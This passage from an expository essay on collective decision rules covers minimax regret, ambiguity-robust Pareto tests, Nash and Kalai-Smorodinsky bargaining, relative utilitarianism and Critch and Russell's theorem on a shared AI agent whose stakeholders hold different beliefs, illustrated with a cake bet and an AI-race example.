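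They repair the condition, as Danan and colleagues do, by applying it only where tastes agree. Suppose that the reform now gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, so both gain if the probability of state 1 is above 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Ann is undecided and Bob is opposed, so neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo. A planner who used only 0.8 would stay within the convex hull but prefer the reform. The repaired condition prevents this by requiring that, for any choice of one prior from each person's set, the planner's set contain some weighted average of those priors. For example, if the priors chosen are 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the planner must consider at least one probability between them.

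This sets a lower limit on the planner's set of priors, alongside Danan and colleagues' upper limit. The planner must keep every prior that all the stakeholders share, and if they all have the same set, the two limits together require the planner to adopt it. With the original French and British ranges, the Commission must consider at least 40 to 50 percent and at most 10 to 60. If the French range shrinks to 10 to 30, 35 percent alone is enough. Oddly, the Commission can settle on a single probability when the governments disagree completely but not when they partly agree, because partial agreement leaves some bets on which both are undecided for the same reasons.

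### Choosing without probabilities

Charles Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) starts with what the evidence supports instead of what each stakeholder believes. The planner lists every state consistent with the data and with credible assumptions, and assigns no probabilities to them. The planner also has a social welfare function, usually the average of people's utilities, which gives each policy a welfare level in each state.

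A policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some, and the planner can discard any dominated policy. When no policy dominates the rest, the planner can use *maximin*, which picks the policy whose worst result is best. (This compares states, whereas the maximin rule discussed earlier compares people.) Manski prefers *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a state is the highest welfare available in that state minus the welfare the policy gives, and the planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

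Suppose that an old treatment gives average welfare of 0.5, and that a new one gives somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Maximin keeps the old treatment, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. Minimax regret splits the patients:

| Share given the new treatment | Regret if it gives 0.3 | Regret if it gives 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 |
| 60 percent | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0 |

At 60 percent the two regrets are equal, and any other share would raise one of them. Splitting also creates a randomised experiment, so the planner can learn from the results before treating the next group. Some object that splitting treats identical patients differently, and Manski replies that every patient had the same chance as the others of getting each treatment. A clinician with one patient can't split, and neither can a government deciding whether to ratify a treaty.

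Dominance requires ranking outcomes by welfare only within each state. Maximin also requires ranking them across states, but replacing welfare with, say, its logarithm never changes the choice. Minimax regret depends on the size of the differences in welfare, and using logarithms reduces the share given the new treatment from 60 percent to about 48 percent.

Maximin generally requires comparing people's utilities, because the planner must rank outcomes in which Ann gains and Bob loses before looking for the worst one. The planner can avoid such comparisons only when one policy is at least as good as the alternatives for everybody in every state.

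### What votes reveal about welfare

In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) asks how much a planner can learn about total welfare from votes, which record only which policy each person prefers. Manski assumes that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale, that the planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, and that everyone votes for the policy that is better for them.

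Utility ranges from 0 to 1, and people vote for the proposal if it gives them higher utility than the status quo and against it if it gives them lower utility. Suppose everyone has utility 0.6 now and 55 percent vote for the proposal. Average utility under the proposal is then above $0.55\times0.6=0.33$ and below $0.55+0.45\times0.6=0.82$. The status quo average of 0.6 lies between these bounds. Manski shows that this is always the case unless the vote is unanimous, so a planner can't tell from a divided vote which policy has higher average utility.

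Under maximin, the planner keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the proposal only if its vote share exceeds average utility under the status quo. Here the vote share is 55 percent and average utility is 0.6, so the planner rejects a proposal that most people want. If average utility were only 0.3, support from 40 percent would be enough. Manski thinks utilitarian societies should consider voting thresholds that rise with people's current welfare, which majority rule ignores.

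This result depends on giving everyone's utility the same range, from 0 to 1. Without an upper limit on utility, the votes would put no upper bound on the supporters' gains. The common range also determines how one person's utility is weighed against another's. Suppose we double the supporters' utilities, so that they run from 0 to 2, and leave everyone else's unchanged. Average utility is now 0.93 under the status quo and between 0.66 and 1.37 under the proposal. Keeping the status quo could forgo up to 0.44, while adopting the proposal could lose at most 0.27, so the minimax-regret choice is now to adopt it, even though nobody's vote or preferences have changed. Manski states that he assumes comparable utilities, and health economists adopt such a scale by convention when they score death as 0 and perfect health as 1, but the scale can't be justified from the votes.

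He also assumes that voters know what the proposal would do for them, which the duellists do not. Without a duel, each has a utility of 5/6 on the rescaled utilities used earlier. Both would vote to fight, so the planner would infer that the duel gives an average utility of more than 5/6. The true average is 1/2, because one of them dies. Votes based on conflicting beliefs can therefore give the planner bounds that exclude the true average.

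### Shared caution instead of a shared belief

A planner might still want to screen agreements for bets when the stakeholders are unsure of the probabilities. The original no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues requires a single belief under which everyone affected would gain. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that this requirement is too narrow for people who face *ambiguity*, or uncertainty to which they can't attach definite probabilities. Such people may have good reasons to trade that no single belief captures.

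They therefore look for a single prior *set* that everyone could share. They assume that people judge a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, a rule called *maxmin expected utility*, which ranks every pair of policies and is more cautious than Bewley's. A change from $g$ to $f$ passes if there is a closed, convex set $C$ of priors such that, for every stakeholder,

$$\min_{p\in C}\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(f(s))\ \ge\ \min_{p\in C}\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(g(s)).$$

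For example, suppose Ann's farm gives her a utility of 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while Bob's gives him the reverse. They can pool their harvests, which loses a little but gives each of them 1.9 in both states. If they shared a single probability of state 1, Ann would gain only if it were below 0.475 and Bob only if it were above 0.525, so pooling fails the original test. But if they shared a prior set from 0.2 to 0.8, each would value their own farm at $0.2\times4=0.8$ and prefer the certain 1.9, so pooling passes.

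Anything that passes the original test, in the version that requires only that nobody lose, also passes this one, because $C$ can contain just one prior. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* proves that the two tests coincide when each person's starting position is the same in every state. If everyone's lowest expected utility over $C$ is at least as high as the utility of their starting position, then the same is true of their expected utility under every prior in $C$, and any of these priors can serve as the shared belief. So the duel still fails, and so does the oil bet if it costs a cent to arrange.

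Pooling the farms lowers the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities from 4 to 3.8 in both states. A planner who added their utilities with equal weights would reject it under every prior, just as such a planner would reject the reform that neither Ann nor Bob could rule out. Unlike that reform, pooling is a change both actively want, because each would rather give up a little utility than depend on odds that nobody knows. That seems a good reason to let them insure each other. It is less clear that a planner should count the same caution in favour of a public policy, where protecting one person may harm another who never asked for protection. Most public policies start from a status quo whose results depend on the state, and in those cases the new test is the more permissive of the two.

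## Choosing among Pareto-optimal policies without comparing utilities

Even when everyone accepts the same probabilities, several policies usually remain on the Pareto frontier. Suppose a planner must choose one of three policies, X, Y and Z, with the expected utilities below. None dominates another.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum, Ann's scale × 10 | Sum, Bob's scale × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
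| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 102 | 30 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 66 | 66 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 91 |

Any of the three can have the highest total utility, depending on the scales. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that bargainers could exploit this by declaring their utilities on a larger scale. Many bargaining theorists therefore accept only rules whose choice doesn't change when we rescale anyone's utility.

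### Multiplying the gains

The best-known rule of this kind dates from 1950 and comes from Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*. Two people can reach any of several agreements, and if they reach none, each gets a fixed utility $d_i$. The pair $(d_A,d_B)$ is the *disagreement point*. Among the policies that leave nobody below it, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the largest product of gains:

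$$\prod_i\,[\,U_i(f)-d_i\,].$$

If both get 0 without an agreement, the products for X, Y and Z are 20, 36 and 9, so Y wins. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten makes the products 200, 360 and 90, and Y still wins. Adding a constant to her utilities doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels out of her gain.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four axioms when lotteries make the attainable set convex:

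- *Pareto optimality*: the chosen point is on the frontier.
- *Scale invariance*: rescaling someone's utility, or shifting its zero, does not change the choice.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
- *Independence*: if some options disappear but the chosen one and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

To see why, rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No attainable point can lie above the line $U_A+U_B=2$, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product. Now suppose every point with non-negative utilities on or below that line were attainable. This larger set is symmetric, so the chosen point must be (1, 1). Removing the added points leaves (1, 1) in place, so by independence it is still the choice.

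Nash's independence axiom, which differs from Arrow's condition of a similar name, mainly ensures that the solution maximises some ranking of utility pairs, as Sprumont (2018) explains in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*. Scale invariance then means that pairs are ranked by the product of their utilities. Nash's axioms also treat two problems alike whenever their utility graphs are the same, even if one is about land and the other about medicine. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated the axioms in terms of the options themselves. To recover Nash's result, he also had to assume that preferences over infeasible options do not affect the choice.

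Ranking options by the product favours sharing. In the earlier case of one dose of medicine and two patients, giving Ann the dose scores $10\times0=0$, splitting it scores $4\times4=16$, and tossing a coin scores $5\times5=25$. Nash's rule therefore ranks the toss above giving Ann the dose, as Diamond wanted, without comparing how well off the two patients are.

The choice does depend on the disagreement point. If Ann would get 5 without an agreement and Bob would still get 0, Z is no longer acceptable to her. X then scores $5\times2=10$ and Y scores $1\times6=6$, so X wins. If lotteries are allowed, the best option is a five-in-eight chance of X and a three-in-eight chance of Y. Ann gets more because her outcome without an agreement is better.

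### Equal shares of what each person could get

Suppose X gave Bob 5 instead of 2 and nothing else changed. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), X would now score 50 and beat Y's 36. Bob would end up with 5 instead of 6, even though the only change made X better for him.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this. Let $m_i$ be the most that person $i$ could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the point on the frontier where

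$$\frac{U_A-d_A}{m_A-d_A}=\frac{U_B-d_B}{m_B-d_B}.$$

Each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Starting from (0, 0), Ann can gain at most 10 and Bob at most 9. Y gives Ann 60 percent of her maximum and Bob 67 percent of his. A lottery that picks X about 8 percent of the time and Y otherwise gives both 63 percent. After X is improved, both can get 70 percent, and Bob's utility rises from 5.7 to 6.3.

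The rule keeps Nash's first three axioms and replaces independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom says that Bob must not end up with less if the options expand so that he could get at least as much as before at every level of utility for Ann, while the most Ann could get stays the same. For larger groups, *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) derives a version that applies maximin to rescaled utilities. It makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

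Abram Demski, who writes about these rules for AI alignment researchers, doubts that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is fairer than Nash's. In his example, two people walk along a road with two dollar bills on it. The first can pick up only one, but if she leaves it, the second can take both. Nash's rule gives them a dollar each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first about 67 cents and the second $1.33, only because the second could have had more. One reply is that the disagreement point in this example should be a dollar each, since each person can be sure of that much without any agreement. Both rules would then give each person a dollar.

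Bargainers usually know what will happen if they fail to agree, an outcome called the disagreement point. A planner often has no clear disagreement point, because the planner will choose a policy whether or not the stakeholders agree. The status quo is one candidate, but there may be no status quo to keep, as when a city must put a piece of land to some use.

### Stretching everyone's utilities to the same range

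*Relative utilitarianism*, the method that Brandl uses for utilities, needs no disagreement point. It adds up everyone's utilities after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

$$R(f)=\sum_i\frac{U_i(f)-\min U_i}{\max U_i-\min U_i}.$$

Ann's utilities for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.56 and 0, and Bob's become 0, 0.57 and 1. The totals are 1, about 1.13 and 1, so Y again has the highest.

Suppose we add a policy W that gives Ann −20 and Bob 2. Nobody has a reason to choose W, because Y dominates it. But W widens Ann's range from 9 units to 30, so her rescaled utilities for X, Y and Z are closer together.

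| Policy | Ann, Bob | Total without W | Total with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 6, 6 | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| Z | 1, 9 | 1 | 1.7 |
| W | −20, 2 | – | 0 |

Adding W switches the choice from Y to Z. Discarding dominated policies first would not prevent this kind of switch. A policy V that gives Ann −20 and Bob 9.1 is on the frontier, because no other policy is as good for Bob. Adding V instead of W also makes Z beat Y, by about 1.69 to 1.43.

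The axioms behind the rule allow W to affect the choice. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from conditions that Brandl describes as roughly weakened versions of Arrow's. Their independence condition, and the axiom about redundant acts that Brandl based on it, let the planner ignore an option only if an equally good substitute remains. W has no such substitute, because no lottery over X, Y and Z is as bad for Ann as W is.

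Ann can also gain by misreporting her preferences. With W on the list, she could claim that Y is as good for her as X, and that Z is as bad as W. Y then wins with a score of about 1.57 against 1 for Z, and she gets 6 instead of 1. Demski notes that people who vote strategically on a fixed scale should give every option either the top score or the bottom one. Some theorists prefer to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that people gain less by pushing their scores apart. If we count every option on the list equally, this method also chooses Y when W is off the list and Z when W is added.

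### Letting one person choose at random

Under *random dictatorship*, the planner draws one stakeholder at random, with equal chances, and adopts that person's favourite policy. The rule uses only each person's first choice, so rescaling utilities has no effect. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and a false answer would then give them a policy they like less. Allan Gibbard proved that with at least three options, any rule that uses only people's rankings, never rewards lying and never ends in a dominated option must be a random dictatorship, though the chances may be unequal.

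Under random dictatorship, Ann would choose X and Bob would choose Z, so each has an expected utility of 5.5. Y would give each of them 6. Y therefore dominates the lottery between X and Z, although neither X nor Z is itself dominated, so random dictatorship can violate ex ante Pareto. Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Adding W makes no difference because it is nobody's favourite, but adding V lowers Ann's expected utility from 5.5 to −5 because Bob slightly prefers V to Z.

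A planner could instead use the random draw only as the disagreement point in Nash's rule. In the original example, Y is the only one of the three policies that gives both people at least 5.5, so the rule selects it. The draw gives a planner without a status quo a disagreement point that treats everyone alike, though V would distort it too.

### Whether these rules avoid comparing people

None of the four rules requires the planner to know whether Ann gains more than Bob loses. Each relies on something else that affects the planner's choice.

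| Rule | Relies on | Choice from X, Y, Z | Choice when W is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, from (0, 0) | Disagreement point | Y | Y |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from (0, 0) | Disagreement point and each person's maximum | Mostly Y, sometimes X | The same |
| Relative utilitarianism | Best and worst options on the list | Y | Z |
| Random dictatorship | Each person's favourite | X or Z, with equal chances | The same |

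Theorists disagree about whether these rules avoid interpersonal comparison or adopt one by convention. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two views of the utilities in a bargaining problem. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions assume that utilities are numbers with no concrete meaning. The other view is that they measure something definite, such as willingness to pay, and that it makes sense to add or equalise them. He argues that the solutions on the two sides are, in a sense, equivalent.

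A calculation shows how close Nash's rule comes to a comparison. Write $g_i$ for person $i$'s gain at the Nash outcome. A small change worth $\delta_A$ to Ann and $\delta_B$ to Bob changes the product by a proportion of about

$$\frac{\delta_A}{g_A}+\frac{\delta_B}{g_B}.$$

If the attainable set is convex, no available change makes this positive, so the Nash outcome also maximises a weighted sum of utilities with weights $1/g_i$. From the disagreement point (0, 0), Ann and Bob each gain 6 at Y, so their weights are equal. Suppose instead that Bob can bring about W if there is no agreement. The disagreement point is then (−20, 2), and the products are 0 for X, 104 for Y and 147 for Z. The Nash outcome is now Z, where Ann gains 21 and Bob gains 7, so a unit of Bob's utility has three times the weight of a unit of Ann's.

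Peitler and Schlag (2023) interpret bargaining rules as the choices of an implicit planner who trades off the parties' benefits. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, held that bargaining itself makes utility differences comparable, because people have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He distinguished comparisons made to find the largest total from those made to find an equitable division. Under Nash's weights, the same outcome achieves both aims because it equalizes the weighted gains and maximizes their total.

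A defender of Nash's rule can say that the calculation produces the weights, so nobody has to choose them. That is enough if the planner claims only to have found a reasonable settlement, given what each side could get without one. But a planner who claims that Z is best for the group has to explain why Bob's utility should count three times as much as Ann's, and Bob's ability to hurt Ann is a poor explanation.

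Demski raises this problem with a dollar that two people have to divide. If they lose the dollar unless they agree, Nash's rule gives each of them 50 cents. But if one of them can also destroy $20 of the other's money for free, and would do so if they failed to agree, Nash's rule gives the person making the threat the whole dollar, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives that person about 95 cents. A planner could refuse to count threats when setting the disagreement point, but people could then misrepresent their preferences to make a threat look like something they would have done anyway. Relative utilitarianism is not affected by who can carry out the threat, but it counts every split of the dollar as equally good, so it can't recommend an even split over any other.

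Relative utilitarianism explicitly treats the gain from worst outcome to best as equal for everyone, and *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several other rules in a similar way. For example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky scale treats the amounts people would pay to move from the default to complete control as equal. Nash's rule doesn't seem to fit this pattern.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that critics have attacked the 0-to-1 scale almost as often as others have proposed it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that if a rich person and a poor person gamble for a dollar, the scale counts winning the same for both. John Isbell and Uzi Segal answered that the scale doesn't describe how much people enjoy their best options. They thought it fair to give everyone's best option the same standing in a collective decision. That answer avoids the factual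 claim that Robbins thought nobody could test, but it is a value judgement that is hard to accept when the poor person needs the dollar for a meal.

### Comparing what people have

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose comparing people by their resources and their preferences over risky amounts of those resources. They assume each person's situation can be described by a level of consumption, and choose a poverty line. They then rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same value and slope at that line. A small amount of extra consumption therefore counts equally for any two people at the poverty line.

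Suppose we measure consumption $c$ in multiples of the poverty line. Ann's preferences over gambles fit the utility function $\ln c$. Bob is less averse to risk, and his preferences fit $2\sqrt c-2$. Both functions equal 0 and have slope 1 at the poverty line, where $c=1$.

| Consumption | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Ann's slope | Bob's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the line | −1.39 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
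| At the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four times the line | 1.39 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The slope measures how much a little extra consumption adds to the total. Among people who dislike risk, the slope is above 1 for anyone below the line and below 1 for anyone above it, so poor people always have priority over those who are not poor. A planner who divides a fixed amount of consumption on this basis lifts everyone above the line if there is enough, and otherwise gives nobody more than the line. At equal consumption, a more risk-averse person has more priority below the line and less above it, because Fleurbaey and Zuber treat risk aversion as a burden that makes bad luck worse and good luck less valuable.

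Relative utilitarianism has no such pattern. Whether a risk-averse person gets priority on its scale depends on the exact shapes of the utility functions. If consumption has no upper limit, there may also be no best outcome to assign a utility of 1.

In this approach, the weights don't depend on which policies are on the list or on who can make threats. But someone has to draw the poverty line, and moving it to four times its old level doubles Ann's weight relative to Bob's. The planner also has to accept that people consuming at the line have equal claims, which is doubtful if one of them is ill, unless the measure of consumption already allows for illness. To apply the method, the planner needs more than the numbers for X, Y and Z, and would have to know how much Ann and Bob would consume under each policy. That is often easier to find out than how much they would enjoy it, and stakeholders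 can at least argue about a poverty line in public.

### The Nash rule when beliefs differ

So far, everyone has accepted the same probabilities. Sprumont extends Nash's product to people who hold different beliefs. His rule ranks policies by

$$\prod_i\,[\,U_i(f)-\min u_i\,]^{\gamma_i},$$

where $U_i$ uses person $i$'s own probabilities, $\min u_i$ is the utility of that person's worst outcome, and the weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1. The weights may depend on people's beliefs but not on their tastes. Nash used one disagreement outcome for everybody, whereas here each person's gain starts from their own worst outcome.

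The rule follows from weak Pareto, a continuity condition and *independence of harmless expansions*. The last condition requires that adding an outcome not change how the planner ranks the existing policies if everyone finds the new outcome at least as good as their original worst one. Sprumont illustrates this with research into treatments for two diseases, each with one patient. If an excellent treatment is possible for both diseases, relative utilitarianism ranks a good treatment for the first and a good treatment for the second equally. If an excellent treatment for the second turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes that patient's best outcome, and relative utilitarianism now ranks it above a good treatment for the first. Under Sprumont's rule the ranking doesn't change, which is useful because the best possible outcome is often hard to identify.

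It avoids switching here, but only because both options leave one patient at their worst outcome and therefore score zero. An excellent treatment for the first disease alone would score zero too. Adding a harmful option can also change the ranking. With equal weights, the rule picks Y from X, Y and Z, but switches to Z when W is added, as relative utilitarianism does.

Since the rule satisfies ex ante Pareto, it also ranks the duel above no duel. If death has utility 0, each man values winning at 6 and no duel at 5. Each believes he has a 90 percent chance of winning, so he values the duel at 5.4. With equal weights, the rule compares the products of the two men's utilities, which are about 29.2 for the duel and 25 for no duel. Yet whoever wins, the other man is dead and the product is zero. Sprumont accepts that his rule breaks some of Savage's axioms, and argues that a collective ranking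 need not satisfy them when people disagree. But he agrees that the Pareto criterion is problematic when people really disagree about what is likely. If the planner instead gives each man an even chance of winning, as averaging their beliefs would, the duel scores $3\times3=9$ against 25, so the planner rejects it.

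## One AI system serving stakeholders with different beliefs

The rules described so far are for choosing a policy once. An AI system makes many choices and observes the world between them, so its policy has to cover everything it might observe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a theorem about the form such a policy must take if it is Pareto optimal for stakeholders with different beliefs. Critch and Russell offered the theorem as a first step towards AI systems that rival parties would be willing to share.

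Suppose Alice and Bob are about to build or buy an agent that will act for both of them. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and then takes an action. It remembers everything it has observed and done, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible history, and may include random choices.

Alice and Bob each model the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, which specifies the possible hidden states, how actions change them, and how likely each state is to produce each observation. The two models must have the same actions and observations but can differ in everything else. Each person also has a utility function over the whole sequence of states. Each uses their own model to evaluate policies before the agent starts, so Pareto optimality here is ex ante.

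### Priorities that follow predictions

Let $h$ be the agent's history so far, made up of observations $o$ and past actions $a$. The theorem says that for any Pareto-optimal policy there are starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, neither of them negative, such that after every history the agent picks the action $x$ that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o\mid a)\,E_A[U_A\mid h,x]\;+\;w_B\,P_B(o\mid a)\,E_B[U_B\mid h,x].$$

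Here $P_A(o\mid a)$ is the probability of the observations under Alice's model, given the agent's past actions. $E_A[U_A\mid h,x]$ is Alice's expected utility under that model if the agent now does $x$ and follows the policy afterwards. This expectation depends on later choices, so one solves for the policy backwards from the last step.

The agent therefore judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more priority to whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob share a model, $P_A$ and $P_B$ are always equal and the priorities stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise the priorities vary with the observations, like the state-dependent weights in the city park example.

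The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can choose between policies at random before it starts, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. As in the earlier geometric argument, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_A\,E_A[U_A]+w_B\,E_B[U_B]$ for some weights that add up to 1.
2. Imagine a single decision problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability $w_A$ the world works as Alice believes and the agent scores her utility, and with probability $w_B$ it works as Bob believes and the agent scores his. A policy's expected score in this mixture is exactly the weighted sum in step 1, so a Pareto-optimal policy is an optimal policy for the mixture.
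3. An optimal agent in a single problem maximises its expected score given what it has seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose Alice's world is now
$$\frac{w_A\,P_A(o\mid a)}{w_A\,P_A(o\mid a)+w_B\,P_B(o\mid a)}.$$
Bob's probability has the same denominator, so dropping it changes no decision and leaves the formula in the theorem.

Critch and Russell state the converse, that every policy of this form is Pareto optimal. This is not quite right, because an agent that gives Bob no weight might throw away a second cake that only Bob wants. The converse holds if both weights are positive, or if "Pareto optimal" means only that no other policy is better for both people at once.

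The coin is imaginary, and it is strange because it links how the world works to whose wishes count. In an earlier solo paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch noted that mixing "is" and "ought" in this way often counts as an error. He also suggested that someone who behaved like this agent might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

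### Betting a cake

Critch and Russell's example is a robot that must divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. One policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them expects

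$$0.9\times30+0.1\times0=27$$

from this policy, against 20 from splitting the cake, so the bet dominates the split.

A robot with fixed priorities cannot match this. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the priority is below one third, splits the cake if her share is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her share is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options and could choose between them by colour, but one person would still expect at most 20.

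The bet follows from the theorem's formula. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the priorities become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9\times30=27$, while splitting it scores $0.9\times20+0.1\times20=20$. If each were only $c$ sure of their colour, giving away the whole cake would score $30c$ and splitting it would still score 20, so the robot bets only when both are more than two-thirds confident. At 60 percent, the observation still shifts the priorities to 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot splits the cake.

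Small disagreements can matter more over many observations. Suppose the agent sees a new cake every day, and Alice thinks each cake has a 60 percent chance of being red while Bob thinks it has a 40 percent chance. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of her priority to his by 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5. When red cakes outnumber green by ten, the ratio has grown about 58-fold. If Alice is right, this takes about fifty days.

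The same arithmetic applies to *Kelly bettors*, who stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that when they bet against each other, their wealth shifts according to Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob started with equal wealth and bet on the cake's colour this way, a red cake would leave Alice with 90 percent of the money. Bob could still spend his 10 percent of the money, but 10 percent of the priority gets him no cake.

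### Applying the no-betting test

Under the test proposed by Gilboa and colleagues, a change can be approved only if there is a single belief that would make both people prefer the change if they both held it. If the shared probability of red is $p$, Alice gains from replacing the split with the bet only when $30p>20$, so $p$ must be above two thirds. Bob gains only when $30(1-p)>20$, so $p$ must be below one third. No shared belief meets both conditions, so the bet fails the test, though the test doesn't rank the split above the bet either.

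The oil bet at least broke even at a shared belief of one half. With the cake, Alice's and Bob's expected gains add up to $30-40=-10$ at every shared belief, because half a cake each is worth more to them in total than a whole cake for one and nothing for the other. The belief-neutral criterion would go further and classify the bet as inefficient.

### Whether bets help people share

Critch and Russell's main practical argument is that if two nations cannot agree on a policy for a joint AI system, each may build its own, and the resulting race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. On a smaller scale, an office team could share one assistant program, or a family could share its robots. Stakeholders are more likely to choose a shared system if it is as attractive as possible to each of them, as each of them judges it.

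Critch gave a more detailed version of this argument in an interview with Filan (2020). Each party has a fallback (its disagreement point), and other people can only guess how much that party values it. If a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, it might needlessly leave one of them worse off than their fallback would.

The strength of this argument depends on what Alice and Bob would get without sharing a robot. Suppose each could stay at home with a smaller cake worth 22 for sure. They would refuse to share a robot that splits the big cake, since that is worth 20 to each, but would accept one that bets, since each expects 27 from it. The bet gets them to cooperate, but whoever is wrong ends up with nothing instead of the smaller cake. No single probability of red would lead both to accept, because Alice would need one above 73 percent and Bob one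 below 27 percent.

Suppose that the fallback is a race, and that each nation gives itself a 90 percent chance of winning. Full control of a shared AI system would be worth 30 to either nation, and an equal say 20. Winning the race would be worth 28, because the winner would have had to rush. Losing would be worth 0. Each nation expects $0.9\times28=25.2$ from racing, so neither will accept an equal say. Both will accept a shared system that also settles a bet like the one on the cake, because each expects $0.9\times30=27$ from it.

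This agreement passes the no-betting test because, if both nations thought they had even chances in the race and the bet, the race would be worth 14 to each and the shared system 15. The race was already a bet, so replacing it with a less wasteful one helps both sides. This seems to be the best case for Critch and Russell's approach. A mediator might do better still by persuading both nations that they are overconfident, because they would accept an equal say if each put its chance of winning below about 71 percent. But mediators often fail at that, and both nations would accept the shared system even if they stayed overconfident.

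### Who gains from the bets

Critch doesn't recommend the theorem as a rule for AI systems. He told Filan that the result is "simultaneously a negative result" and that many bad outcomes can follow from it. In his worst case, someone implements the formula, everybody agrees to it because it looks good by their own beliefs, and the people with wrong beliefs suffer badly as a result. He sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation and says he doesn't know the right balance.

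Under this rule, overconfidence does not benefit a stakeholder in the long run. Suppose 70 percent of cakes are red, Alice gives red a 99 percent chance each time, and Bob gives it 50 percent. Each red cake almost doubles her priority relative to his, but each green one cuts it to a fiftieth. After seven red cakes and three green ones, her relative priority has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value. With a single cake, however, she can gain from overconfidence. Suppose she and Bob start with equal priority and he gives red a 40 percent chance. If the cake is red, her 99 percent estimate gives her about 71 percent of the priority and the whole cake, while an accurate estimate of 70 percent would have given her only half the cake. She has a 70 percent chance of gaining from her exaggerated belief. Many important decisions are more like a single cake than a long series of cakes.

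Even when the rule rewards accuracy, it's unclear why better forecasters' interests should count for more. Filan pointed out that the stock market also rewards people who know more and seems fairly stable. Critch replied that the market concentrates resources on people and institutions that predict well, and that Occupy Wall Street was a revolt against that. Filan also noted that investors who know little about individual companies can protect themselves by buying an index fund.

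Stakeholders in a shared AI system can protect themselves in a similar way, by giving some probability to other people's models. If Bob gives Alice's model a 10 percent chance of being right, then his probability for any series of observations is at least a tenth of hers. His priority relative to hers therefore never falls below a tenth of its starting value, however long the agent runs. A stakeholder who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all priority. The rule thus penalizes dogmatic people most, which makes it somewhat less troubling, but people often become dogmatic because they have had little access to information.

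The agent's use of each person's own beliefs can also harm people whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose Bob is convinced that a useless treatment works 90 percent of the time, and under his model no evidence could change that estimate. The agent judges his interests by his model, so it never has a reason to look for a better treatment for him. As his predictions fail, it gives his health less priority. A planner who averaged people's beliefs and kept fixed weights on their utilities would learn from the same evidence that the treatment is useless and try to find Bob one that works. The planner's response seems much closer to what Bob would want from an AI system, although he would not have chosen it in advance.

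A referee for the machine-learning conference NIPS, which accepted a later version of the work as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often seem to prefer a fair plan to an efficient one that is unfair to them. One could reply that utilities should already include any dislike of unfairness. Even then, each person in the cake example sees only a 10 percent chance of losing, so they would still prefer the bet unless losing were worse than −70 to them, on a scale where half a cake is worth 20.

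### What Alice and Bob know about each other

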